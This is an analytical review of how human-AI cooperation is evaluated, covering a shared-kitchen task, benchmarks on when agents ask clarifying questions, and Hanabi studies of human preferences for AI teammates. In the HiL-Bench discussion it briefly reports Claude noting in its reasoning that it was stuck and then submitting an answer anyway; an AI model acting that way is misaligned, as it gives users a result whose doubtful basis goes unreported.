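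To test agents on unfamiliar behaviour, the team split the recordings into two groups with no participants in common and trained agents on each. Agents then played with partners trained on either the same group (seen behaviour) or the other group (unseen behaviour). Finally, 32 people played with the agents.

The main comparison was between diffusion policy and BASS, the team's own method. Diffusion policy is an imitation method that can represent several distinct ways of acting instead of blending them into one. BASS starts from diffusion policy and adds training examples made by combining one player's moves with a different partner's moves from another recording. During play, it also predicts the results of four possible actions and picks the one that should bring the objects closest to the goal. The table shows the share of objects delivered, counting medium and large objects double, with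 standard errors.

| Partner | Diffusion policy | BASS |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on the same people | 32% ± 3 | 35% ± 3 |
| Agent trained on different people | 26% ± 2 | 30% ± 2 |
| Real people | 39% ± 5 | 65% ± 7 |

Unfamiliar behaviour seems to make the task harder. Two simpler imitation methods lost nearly a third of their score when the partner came from the other group. Diffusion policy lost 21% and BASS 14%, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that BASS is more robust. But the standard errors are so large that the difference between these two drops could easily be noise.

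With real people, BASS leads by 27 points, roughly three times the standard error of the difference, compared with only 4 points with unseen simulated partners. A developer who relied on the simulated test would have seen little reason to prefer BASS. Both methods also delivered more objects with people than with other agents, even though the agents had never met these people. This is probably because people are better at the game than the imitations and can make use of a capable partner where an imitation would get stuck. If so, the gap between seen and unseen partners gives some indication of how unfamiliar habits affect performance, but the absolute scores depend heavily on the partner's skill.

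Kang and colleagues used three measures besides deliveries. One gives credit for moving objects part of the way, and another checks whether the two players push in the same direction when they carry something together. The third, waiting time, records how long a player holding a medium or large object waits for help. Waiting time comes closest to measuring whether an agent can infer what its partner is trying to do. When paired with people, diffusion policy scored 0.49 on it and BASS 0.34, where lower is better. But the researchers point out that an agent may cause a long wait either because it didn't detect that its partner needed help or because it did but had trouble getting round an obstacle.

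In the review of common failures, the rate at which the agent held on to an object it should have handed over fell from 0.80 to 0.34 with BASS, and failures to grip large objects fell from 0.91 to 0.48. Failures to come and help, which are most directly connected with reading the partner's needs, fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, so much of the gain may have come from better handling of objects.

None of the four measures records which plan the person wanted to follow, so an agent that insisted on its own plan could score well if people gave in to it. The questionnaire addresses this more directly. In separate items, people rated whether the agent followed the player's lead and whether it understood the player's intention and offered help. They rated BASS significantly higher on the second item.

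### When the agent can ask

When more than one response is reasonable, an agent that uses language can often find out which one the person wants by asking. For example, someone who bought two shirts last week might ask an assistant to return "the shirt I bought last week". The assistant can guess, with a fair chance of being right, or ask which shirt they mean.

Marking only the final result has the same weakness as accepting either item in the kitchen. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents video from a camera worn by the user, along with shopping requests and similar tasks. In some tasks, the video left more than one possible target, and the agent could ask a question to settle which one the user meant. The score depended only on the final state of the website, so an agent that guessed the right target got the same credit as one that made sure.

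The most informative experiment on this so far is *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026). Trained annotators put three to five gaps in each of 300 software and database tasks, for a total of 1,131. Of these gaps, 42% were missing details that the task required. Another 36% were ambiguous requests, such as a query about "countries in the Middle East" that didn't say which countries to include. The other 22% were contradictions in the person's instructions.

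Each gap had to have one definite answer that an agent couldn't reasonably guess or find by searching. The agent could ask a simulated human questions. If a question was about one of the gaps, the simulated human gave the missing answer, and otherwise it replied that the question was irrelevant. The researchers also checked that agents almost never completed the tasks without asking, and that at least one model could complete most of them when it had all the answers.

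They scored the questions as well as the finished work. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant. Ask-F1 combines the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This formula gives a low score if either part is low. An agent that finds 80% of the gaps but asks 50 questions, of which only 8% are relevant, scores 14.5%.

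| Model | Completed with all answers given | Completed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
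| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

Each model had three attempts at a task and needed only one success. Even so, completion rates fell sharply when the models had to work out what to ask, partly because missing a single gap is enough to fail the task. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, and the chances are independent, it finds all four only about 14% of the time.

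The models also went wrong in different ways. On the database tasks, the two GPT models asked few questions and missed most of the gaps. Gemini found far more of them, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. A developer couldn't tell from the completion rate alone which of these problems to fix.

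Ask-F1 can't replace the completion rate, because unnecessary questions lower Ask-F1 but don't stop an agent from finishing. On the software tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 but completed the most tasks (about 14, compared with 8 for Gemini), though these numbers are small.

Some of these gaps aren't visible in the request. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude read the database requests but not explore the databases, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent often has to start the work before it can tell that something is unclear, so a test that shows it only a vague sentence would miss many of these gaps.

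The experiment mainly covers hidden intentions and mistakes by the person making the request. It provides less evidence about preferences, because every gap has one fixed answer and the simulated human always knows it.

### Which questions deserve credit

A question can be sensible even if the evaluator didn't expect it. For this reason, *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to ask all the necessary questions but doesn't penalise extra ones. Its 516 tasks involve everyday apps. In 102 of them, the only obstacle is an unclear request, and the best agent succeeded on half of these. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 42% of tasks when it had to ask, 78% when it had the answers from the start and 13% when the simulated user refused to answer.

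Leaving out precision avoids penalizing reasonable questions, but it also lets an agent ask about everything without penalty. Counting how often an agent asks is even worse. *CLEAT* (2026) found that methods with similar rates of asking on vague requests could differ substantially in how well they judged whether a question was needed. Evaluators can see this difference only if they test clear requests as well as vague ones. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), which tests data-science agents, instructions that encouraged questions led agents to ask more on both clear and ambiguous tasks. Instructions that discouraged questions reduced the unnecessary ones but often suppressed useful ones too. Neither kind of instruction made agents much better at judging when to ask.

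An agent may also notice that a request is ambiguous and still not ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) asked language models to judge whether questions were ambiguous and, separately, to answer them. The models often recognised the ambiguity when asked about it directly, but when asked to answer the questions, they overwhelmingly did so without seeking clarification. Giving them background documents made them even less likely to ask. Testing whether a model can recognise ambiguity is therefore no substitute for observing how it responds to ambiguous requests.

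How often a model asks questions also depends on the software around it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. When instructions were unclear, the models asked questions in about 9% to 11% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 27% in the fourth. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models, so a low rate isn't necessarily caused by the model.

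Huang and colleagues' results also show how a hidden standard can make an agent look worse than it is. One version of the tasks left a rule out of the instructions, such as a ban on using certain data. The agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke the missing rule each time, so their success rate was zero. An agent can't be expected to obey a rule that nobody mentioned, and asking about every possible rule would exhaust the user. Some of those actions might have been risky enough to justify a question, but the success rate doesn't show how many. Huang and colleagues report completion and rule-breaking separately, so readers can see how often each occurred.

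Whether an agent should ask also depends on how much time a wrong guess would waste. In the invented kitchen, where people keep strictly to their habits, always fetching an onion loses 0.8 time steps on average, so a question that takes longer than that isn't worth asking. If each kind of clash wasted 10 steps, the best guess would lose 4 on average, and a quick question would be worth asking.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to measure part of this trade-off by removing details from long tasks and running agents on them repeatedly. They counted a detail as critical if the agents always failed without it, and as harmless to omit if they always succeeded. Evaluators can use this method to find which missing details matter, at least for the agents tested.

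Pu and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user's time. When told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and being able to ask raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points. When told that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions and the gain was 16.7 points. Whether about 9 points of extra progress justify 142 more questions depends on how much the user's time is worth, which they didn't estimate.

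*Is That Clear?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about letting users decide which questions were worth asking. In an experiment with 180 people, a language model asked some participants clarifying questions before answering and answered others directly. Some of the answers contained deliberate errors. People agreed with the faulty passages more often after clarifying questions (66% against 57%) and reported fewer of the errors (30% against 38%). These differences are modest, with 180 faulty answers in each group. But if they replicate, being asked good questions makes people less careful about checking the answer, and their approval becomes a less reliable guide to whether the agent understood them.

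## Equal scores and unequal preference in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game with a shared score. In a 2021 experiment, people scored about equally well with two agents but clearly preferred one of them.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card in the piles, so the top score is 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so players can see their partner's cards but never their own.

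On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or a number and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches it. The pair starts with eight hint tokens and spends one on each hint. They earn a token back by discarding a card or completing a pile. Playing a card that doesn't fit costs a life, and the game ends when the pair has lost three. (Under the published rules the pair then scores zero, but many researchers let them keep their points.)

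### Reading a hint

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed the game as a test for AI and calculated that players can give at most 29 hints. There are 25 cards to play, and identifying one takes both its colour and its number. A hint can cover several cards at once, but there still aren't enough hints to identify them all, so players have to infer more from a hint than its literal content.

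Suppose the piles are empty, and a player who can see no other red cards learns that one of their own is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so going by the hint alone, playing the card would fail 70% of the time. But a sensible partner is unlikely to use a hint on a red 4 this early, so the card is probably a 1 and the player should play it.

Bard and colleagues describe a more elaborate trick, called the finesse, for games with more than two players. Alice tells Carol about a red 2, although nobody has played the red 1. Carol will take this as a suggestion to play the 2. Bob, whose turn comes before Carol's, can see that the 2 can't be played yet. The hint only makes sense if Bob is holding the red 1, so Bob plays it, and one hint gets two cards onto the pile.

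Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much people read into hints. They calculated how often cards would fail if players relied only on the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. In 425 online games between people, the predicted failure rate was 31.4%, but the actual rate was 5.3%. Users of the website where they played publish shared rules, called conventions, for what a hint implies, so the difference would probably be smaller among casual players.

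### Training without private conventions

Agents that learn by self-play also develop conventions, but these can be arbitrary. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes one agent that named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card". A separately trained agent took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination explains its solution with a lever game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers look alike and are worth 1 point each, while the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 point with its own copy, but a stranger can't know which one it chose. If both strangers pick at random among the nine, they match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They do much better if both choose the tenth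 lever, which gives them 0.9 every time.

Other-Play is a training method that leads agents to choices like the odd lever. The agent still practises with a copy of itself, but the method relabels whatever the rules treat as interchangeable. In the notation used earlier, it looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ *J*(π, φ(π)) ]

where φ is a random relabelling and φ(π) is the same policy with its labels changed. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so φ is one of the 120 ways to rearrange five colours. A private code such as "blue means discard your first card" then fails in practice, because the partner may see the blue cards as green. The agent earns more by giving hints that work whatever the colours are.

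Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. Some also learned a side task, predicting whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown.

| Training | Score with itself | Score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the side task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with the side task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

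Shuffling the colours doesn't remove every private convention. Agents can still attach special meanings to number hints, because the numbers are not interchangeable (a 1 has to be played before a 2). *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that Other-Play agents typically hint a card's number to mean "play this", and the partner often plays the card without knowing its colour. An agent can also give all five colours the same hidden meaning. Hu and colleagues found an agent that used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

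Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play. This was encouraging, although the players weren't experts and nobody asked them what they thought of the agents.

### The experiment

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared Other-Play with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. The team chose Other-Play as the best available learned agent for playing with unfamiliar partners. SmartBot averaged 23 points with a copy of itself, the best result for any rule-based agent, but the team found no earlier tests of it with people or unfamiliar agents.

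The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it more. Ross Allen, one of them, explained why in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account of the study. If two agents could play well together the first time they were paired, a person who knew the game should be able to play well with one of them too, and people generally like a partner they do well with.

Twenty-nine adults took part by video call. After a practice game, each played three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers balanced the order of the agents across participants and didn't reveal which was which. After each game, participants rated 12 statements, most of them adapted from earlier work on human-robot teamwork, on a scale from 1 to 7. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the "first agent" with the "second agent".

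The scores did not differ detectably by agent (p = 0.709). But the participants significantly favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions:

- which agent they preferred playing with
- which they trusted more
- which they understood better
- which understood them better
- which was the better Hanabi player
- which was more reliable
- which had a better understanding of the game

Participants were split on the eighth question, about which agent caused more mental workload. A low workload wasn't necessarily a good sign, because some said they had stopped making an effort with Other-Play out of frustration. One complained about giving it information "and he just throws it away".

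The statistical tests in the paper support the conclusion that participants' answers favoured SmartBot on average, which is weaker than MIT Lincoln Laboratory's claim that all 29 participants clearly preferred it.

Some participants preferred SmartBot even though they had done very well with Other-Play. Three participants reached 24 points with Other-Play, one of them twice, and all three preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. The participant with the highest combined total also preferred SmartBot, but one step less strongly.

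| Participant | Self-rated experience (1–7) | Total over three games with Other-Play | Total over three games with SmartBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 24 with Other-Play | 7 | 57 | 28 |
| Reached 24 with Other-Play | 7 | 68 | 48 |
| Reached 24 with Other-Play | 6 | 70 | 35 |
| Highest combined total | 7 | 68 | 54 |

Across all the games, people's ratings of how well the team was playing correlated only weakly with the score (*r* ≈ 0.28), so the score accounts for about 8% of the variation in those ratings. Their ratings of their own play and of the agent's play did not correlate significantly with the score.

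These correlations pool everyone's answers, though. An expert may be disappointed with 15 points while a beginner is delighted, so the correlation between each person's ratings and their own scores could be higher than 0.28.

### Experienced players disliked Other-Play more

The team also divided the participants by experience, counting the 19 who rated theirs above 5 out of 7 as experts and the other 10 as novices. This is a broad definition of a novice, since it includes anyone who chose 5.

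Experts and novices gave SmartBot similar ratings, but experts rated Other-Play lower than novices did on all five statements compared. These statements covered how well the team was playing, teamwork, comfort, and whether the person and the agent understood each other's intentions. On four of the five, the gap was more than one standard deviation.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the p-values, because the tests counted each person's three ratings of an agent as if they came from three different people. If each person counted only once, a gap of one standard deviation between groups of 10 and 19 people would have a p-value of about 0.02. That is still reasonable evidence, but much weaker than the p-values below 0.0001 that the team reports.

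Siu and colleagues suggest that experts recognise familiar situations and know what usually works in them, which saves a lot of thought. A partner with strange habits makes this knowledge less useful. They point out that experience correlated significantly with score in games with SmartBot but not with Other-Play. However, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, and this difference is far too small to show that experience helped more with one agent than the other.

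The effect of expertise also makes the overall preference harder to generalise. About two thirds of the participants were experts, so a group with more beginners might have shown a weaker preference. But the researchers argue that experts are likely to be the first to use such systems at work, which would make their opinion especially important.

### Were the scores really equal?

A p-value of 0.709 means that if there were no real difference between people's scores with the two agents, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 71% of the time. The test could still have missed a real difference, so the result doesn't show that people score equally well with both agents.

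The study's results allow a rough estimate of how large that difference could be. For ten of the 29 participants, the three-game totals with the two agents were at least 17 points apart. If these differences follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 18 points, or 6 points per game. With 29 people, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of about 3 points per game.

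Luck with the cards probably added to the variation, since the researchers didn't give both agents the same decks. To support a claim of equality, they would have needed to decide in advance what difference was negligible and then show that any plausible difference was smaller.

SmartBot may really have been a point or two better, which could explain part of the preference for it, but not why people who scored much higher with Other-Play still preferred SmartBot. These few cases are better evidence than the overall averages that something besides the score affected people's preferences.

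The study provides much less evidence about learned agents in general, because it included only one rule-based agent, SmartBot, and one learned agent, Other-Play. The two also differ in more than how they were built, since SmartBot's rules include common human conventions, while Other-Play learned without any human games.

A larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), found that some learned agents were among the highest rated. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 people did rate a rule-based agent well above a learned one, but the study used a different pair of agents. The particular agent seems to matter more than whether it learned to play or follows written rules.

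### A missing quality or unfamiliar habits

Siu and colleagues take the preference as a sign that the score doesn't measure something important. Participants found Other-Play harder to understand and less reliable, which are disadvantages in a partner even if the game goes well. A person who can't predict an agent may not know when to rely on it. A person who dislikes it may stop trying, as some participants did, or refuse to use it. Six games in an experiment wouldn't reveal much of this harm, because the participants had agreed to finish them.

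But people may not have been used to Other-Play's conventions. An experienced player who gets a number hint may take it as a warning to keep a card, when the agent means "play this". If the agent then discards a card that the person had tried to save, it seems to have ignored the hint. SmartBot had an advantage because its conventions were already familiar. This would also explain why experts were harsher on Other-Play, as they had more expectations for it to break.

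Fukushima and colleagues provide some indirect support for this explanation with an analysis of earlier games in which people played with three rule-based agents. Judging only by the literal content of the hints, the cards people played should have failed at similar rates with each agent, between 38% and 41%. But the actual failure rates were 14% and 18% with the two agents that chose hints by considering what they wanted the person to do, and 34% with the third, which didn't. The difference remained when the researchers compared games by the same people. How much a person can learn from a hint therefore depends on who gives it, although these results don't show whether people would eventually learn to interpret the third agent's hints.

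People can learn new conventions quickly with each other. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) reports a small study in which pairs of people tried to choose matching actions. In one task, three pairs chose different actions on their first try, and all three matched by their fifth. Both people in a pair could adapt, but the Other-Play agent didn't change its policy between games, so a person playing with it would have had to do all the adjusting.

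Three games give participants little time to learn a partner's habits. Scores improved from the first set of three games to the second (p = 0.009), but participants had changed partners between sets, so they had probably got better at the game or the interface rather than at reading one agent. Improvement within each set would be better evidence of learning a partner's habits, but it fell just short of significance (p = 0.061). The researchers also tested whether ratings changed from game to game. Some of these effects were significant, but the paper doesn't report them. They might show whether people had begun to like Other-Play more by the third game.

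Unfamiliarity alone doesn't easily explain the high scorers. The participant who scored 70 points averaged more than 23 per game, so the pair's conventions can't have interfered much. More practice could hardly have raised the score, though it might have made the agent less tiring to play with. Perhaps this person had to work hard to understand the agent's hints, and the score didn't reflect that effort.

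A longer experiment could help separate the two explanations. People could play 50 games with each agent, and half of them could read a description of its conventions first. If Other-Play's ratings caught up with SmartBot's, unfamiliarity would be the likely cause. If people learned to predict Other-Play and still disliked it, that would be stronger evidence that it lacked something the score doesn't measure. Allen expected that people would trust the agent much more if it could explain its odd moves afterwards, even if its play didn't change.

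Developers can also change the agent instead of waiting for people to get used to it. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Hanabi agent trained on recorded human games, with its play kept close to what people do. The agent outperformed human experts when paired with unfamiliar partners of varied skill. That result is based on scores, so it doesn't show that people enjoyed playing with the agent.

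The dislike may still matter even if it would fade with practice. Someone who will use an agent every day for years can spend a week learning its habits, so a rating from the first afternoon would be a poor guide to which agent to choose. But unfamiliar habits are a real fault in an agent that someone will use only once.

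## Which automatic measures predicted people's ratings in Hanabi

The 2021 Hanabi experiment compared only two agents, so it couldn't show which properties of an agent people like. In 2025, Siu and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 241 people and eight agents. They looked for measures that can be computed from games played only by agents and that predict how people will rate an agent as a teammate. Such a measure could replace human ratings during training, when agents play far too many games for people to judge them all.

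### The experiment

Each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, and the researchers analysed the last three with each. They chose the agents and their order at random, and participants knew them only as the "first bot" and the "second bot". Participants earned $5 plus a dollar for every point of their average score, up to $30 in total, so they had a reason to want a partner they scored well with.

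After each set of four games, participants marked how far they agreed with eight statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating. These statements covered teamwork, trust, predictability, how well the person and the agent understood each other's intentions, and whether the team would do well in future. (The paper gives the rating a range of 0 to 35, although six seven-point answers span 36 points.)

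The screen also had a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable", which participants were to press whenever they thought this of the agent's last move. The researchers gave no examples of questionable moves, to avoid influencing people, and explained that pressing the button wouldn't change how the agent played.

Two of the eight agents, SmartBot and Other-Play, came from the 2021 study. The others were HolmesBot, a second rule-based program; Any-Play, a learned agent whose training encourages diverse play; three versions of a learned agent called Off-Belief; and RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random.

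### What the computer measured

The researchers had every agent in a larger pool play 125 games with every other agent and calculated several kinds of measures from these games.

Some of the measures were average game scores. Other-Play, for example, scored 23.9 with a copy of itself, 23.0 with a separately trained Other-Play agent and 16.4 with agents built by other methods. The last two are both cross-play scores, but playing with an agent built by the same method is clearly much easier. For comparison, the researchers also used the scores from the games with people.

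Another measure was the variety of an agent's actions. A player in the two-player game has 20 possible actions: play or discard any of five cards, or hint any of five colours or five numbers. If *p*(*x*) is the share of turns on which the agent takes action *x*, its variety is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*)

An agent that always discards its first card has a variety of 0, and one that uses all 20 actions equally often has a variety of about 3. The agents other than RandomBot scored between 2.56 and 2.82, equivalent to choosing evenly among 13 to 17 actions. The researchers also calculated variety for pairs of actions, each made up of one player's move and the other's response.

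They also measured how closely one player's action is linked to the other's next action, which they call instantaneous coordination. Suppose Alice hints red half the time and blue half the time. If Bob always plays a card after red and discards after blue, Alice's hint determines Bob's move, and the measure is log 2, or about 0.69. If Bob plays and discards equally often after either hint, the measure is 0. The measure doesn't depend on whether Bob's response is a good move.

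Finally, they counted moves that are plainly good or bad given what the agent knows about its own cards. Discarding a card it knows it could play is bad, and so is playing one it knows won't fit. Playing a card it knows will fit is good, though another move might sometimes be better. The researchers expected people to notice these moves because recognising them takes little planning ahead.

### Weak predictors

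The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the teamwork rating.

| Measure | Without RandomBot | With RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Self-play score | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Cross-play score, same training method | 0.23 | – |
| Cross-play score, different methods | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.37 |
| Variety of actions | 0.30 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Variety of action-response pairs | 0.23 | 0.47 |
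| Instantaneous coordination | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| Playing a card known not to fit | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.33 |
| Playing a card known to fit | 0.17 | 0.42 |

RandomBot loses very quickly, and people gave it the lowest ratings, so a measure can correlate highly with the ratings just by separating RandomBot from the other agents. The results without RandomBot are more useful, because a developer doesn't need a special measure to reject an agent that plays at random.

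Without RandomBot, all the correlations are fairly weak. The score with people accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings, even though people earned more money for a better score. Instantaneous coordination, the best predictor, accounts for about 11%. Siu and colleagues point out that people playing Hanabi have little to judge a partner by except its play. They think that if no measure predicts ratings well even here, a general-purpose measure for less restricted tasks is unlikely.

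Cross-play with agents from other methods was an especially poor predictor of people's ratings. Other-Play and Any-Play scored highest on this measure, but people rated them low. Developers often use cross-play to judge how an agent will do with people, and this result is a reason not to rely on it. However, the result depends on the test partners, and the researchers could not include any agents trained to imitate people because their builders had not released them.

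### The learned agents that people liked

The Off-Belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people can like a learned agent. Hu, Lerer and colleagues designed the method to stop agents from developing private codes during training (*Off-Belief Learning*, 2021).

At level 1, the agent chooses its move as if a random player had made all the moves so far. A random player has no reason for choosing one hint over another, so when the agent learns that a card is green, it concludes only that the card is green. But it assumes that its partner will play sensibly from now on, so it still learns to give useful hints. A level 2 agent interprets earlier moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, so it can infer that its partner probably hinted at a card for a good reason. Each higher level builds on the one below in the same way.

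In theory, this training always leads to the same policy, so separately trained agents should play well together. In practice, level 4 agents score almost as well with agents from other training runs (23.8) as with themselves (24.1). Fukushima and colleagues later applied their measure of how much players read into hints to these agents. The failure rate predicted from the hints' literal content was 7.8% at level 1 and 22.3% at level 4, but level 4 agents actually failed less often, 2.5% of the time compared with 6.3% at level 1.

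In the 2025 results, SmartBot and Other-Play had similar teamwork ratings. This looks more like a partial failure to reproduce the 2021 finding than the broad support Siu and colleagues describe, since most people in 2021 preferred SmartBot when asked to compare the two. One possible reason is that the new study had many more beginners. Only 93 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or above out of 7, and in 2021 the players who disliked Other-Play most were the experienced ones.

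Tests with models trained to imitate human players would have ranked Off-Belief above Other-Play, as people did. Hu and colleagues paired both kinds of agent with a clone trained on human games. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) used stronger imitations, which were trained on over 100,000 human games and then trained further by playing together, with their play kept close to that of humans.

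| Test partners | Source | Other-Play | Off-Belief, level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents built by other methods | Siu and colleagues | 16.4 | 13.5 |
| Clone of human players | Hu and colleagues | 8.6 | 16.8 |
| Stronger imitations of human players | Dizdarević and colleagues | 13.9 | 21.0 |

The three studies may not have used the same trained copies of each agent, but the reversal is large. The real people in the 2025 experiment also scored higher with the Off-Belief agents than with Other-Play. So cross-play failed here partly because its test partners didn't play like people. The comparison covers only two agents, so it doesn't show that scores with imitation humans predict ratings in general.

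Other-Play's scores in the challenge also varied widely. Its median score was 19, so given its average, the worse half of its games must have averaged less than 9.

### Seven agents behind hundreds of ratings

Each measure taken from games between agents gives one number per agent, so the predicted rating is the same for everyone who played with SmartBot, however they rated it. Without RandomBot, these measures have only seven distinct values for predicting hundreds of ratings, and cross-play within a training method has only five.

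This makes the p-values misleading. The researchers calculated them as if every rating were separate evidence about the measure, and most came out at 0.001 or less. They acknowledge that the large number of participants helped make the values so low. But ratings of the same seven agents from another 1,000 people would show more precisely how much people like those agents, while adding very little evidence about whether action variety predicts ratings of other agents. Comparing each agent's average rating with its action variety gives seven points, so a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

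The low correlations may also understate how well the measures rank agents. If differences between agents account for 16% of the variation in ratings, and differences between people and games account for the rest, even a measure that matched the agents' average ratings perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.4 with the individual ratings. In that case, the 0.30 for action variety would correspond to about 0.75 across the agents, which is quite good, though with seven agents it would only just be significant.

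Three of the seven are also versions of Off-Belief. They have the most varied actions and the lowest instantaneous coordination, and they almost never discard a card they know they could play. Because people liked these three, any property they share will correlate with ratings, whether or not it is why people liked them. Several of the correlations may largely reflect people's preference for these three.

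Removing a single agent can also change the result. Without RandomBot, there was essentially no relationship between ratings and how often an agent played a card it knew wouldn't fit. When the researchers removed HolmesBot as well, agents that did this more often had significantly lower ratings. HolmesBot's games tend to be short, so it rarely learns enough about its cards to make this mistake.

These problems weaken the paper's most surprising claim, that an agent's average score with other agents predicts its rating better than its average score with people. The self-play score predicts ratings better than the score with people when RandomBot is included (0.45 against 0.35), but slightly worse when RandomBot is excluded (0.17 against 0.20).

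The other evidence for the claim is the 0.23 for cross-play within a training method. But this figure covers only the five learned agents, because rule-based agents have no separately trained versions. The 0.20 for the score with people covers all seven agents. Even if both figures covered the same agents, a difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

The claim also compares a self-play score averaged over many games with each participant's own score from three games, which depends on their skill and luck with the cards. A fairer comparison would average the human scores for each agent first.

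The comparison between measures also somewhat favours instantaneous coordination. The researchers expected ratings to peak at a middle value of this measure, because a pair that only reacts to the last move may neglect longer plans, so they fitted a curve to it and straight lines to the others. A curve of this kind always fits at least as well as a line, so some of the 0.33 may come from the extra flexibility.

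### Do people punish bad moves?

According to Siu and colleagues, a 1% increase (meaning one percentage point) in discards of cards known to be playable causes the teamwork rating to fall by nine points, about a quarter of the scale. But the seven agents made this mistake on only 0% to 0.5% of their turns, so the fitted line covers a fall of at most about 4.5 points. Extending the line to RandomBot, which made the mistake on 4.1% of turns, would put its rating 37 points below that of an agent that never made it, a gap larger than the whole scale.

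The word "causes" is also too strong. SmartBot and HolmesBot made the mistake most often, and they also differ from the Off-Belief agents in many other ways. Many participants probably never saw the mistake. The human games that Dizdarević and colleagues released last about 65 turns, so an agent takes about 130 turns in four games. SmartBot made the mistake on 0.4% of its turns in games with other agents. At that rate, about 59% of its human partners would never see the mistake before rating it. The rate may be higher in games with people, but the small differences between agents more likely reflect something else than directly cause such a large drop.

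The questionable-move button gives more direct evidence that people notice these moves and object to them. In 43% of the cases where people pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent's information had already shown that the card wouldn't fit. Such moves are rare. Other-Play, one of the agents that made them most often, did so on only about 1.2% of its turns in games with other agents. If a third of its turns were plays, that is less than 4% of the cards it played.

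But 57% of the presses after a play, and 87% of those after a discard, did not follow either of these mistakes. The agent may have discarded a card that the person was trying to save, for example. Neither figure covers hints, which in 2021 were a common source of misunderstanding. It would help to check whether people who saw one of these mistakes rated the agent lower than people who played with the same agent and didn't see one. That would separate the effect of the mistake from everything else about the agent.

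### Training on a predictor of preference

Siu and colleagues suggest using measures like these to train agents. The simplest way would be to add them to the reward:

training reward = game score + Σ *w*ᵢ *m*ᵢ

where *m*ᵢ is a measure and *w*ᵢ is its weight. They suggest that their correlation results could help set the weights. But the measures overlap so much that when the researchers tried to estimate all their effects together, the results were unstable, so they analysed each one separately. Using those separate results as weights would count the same quality several times.

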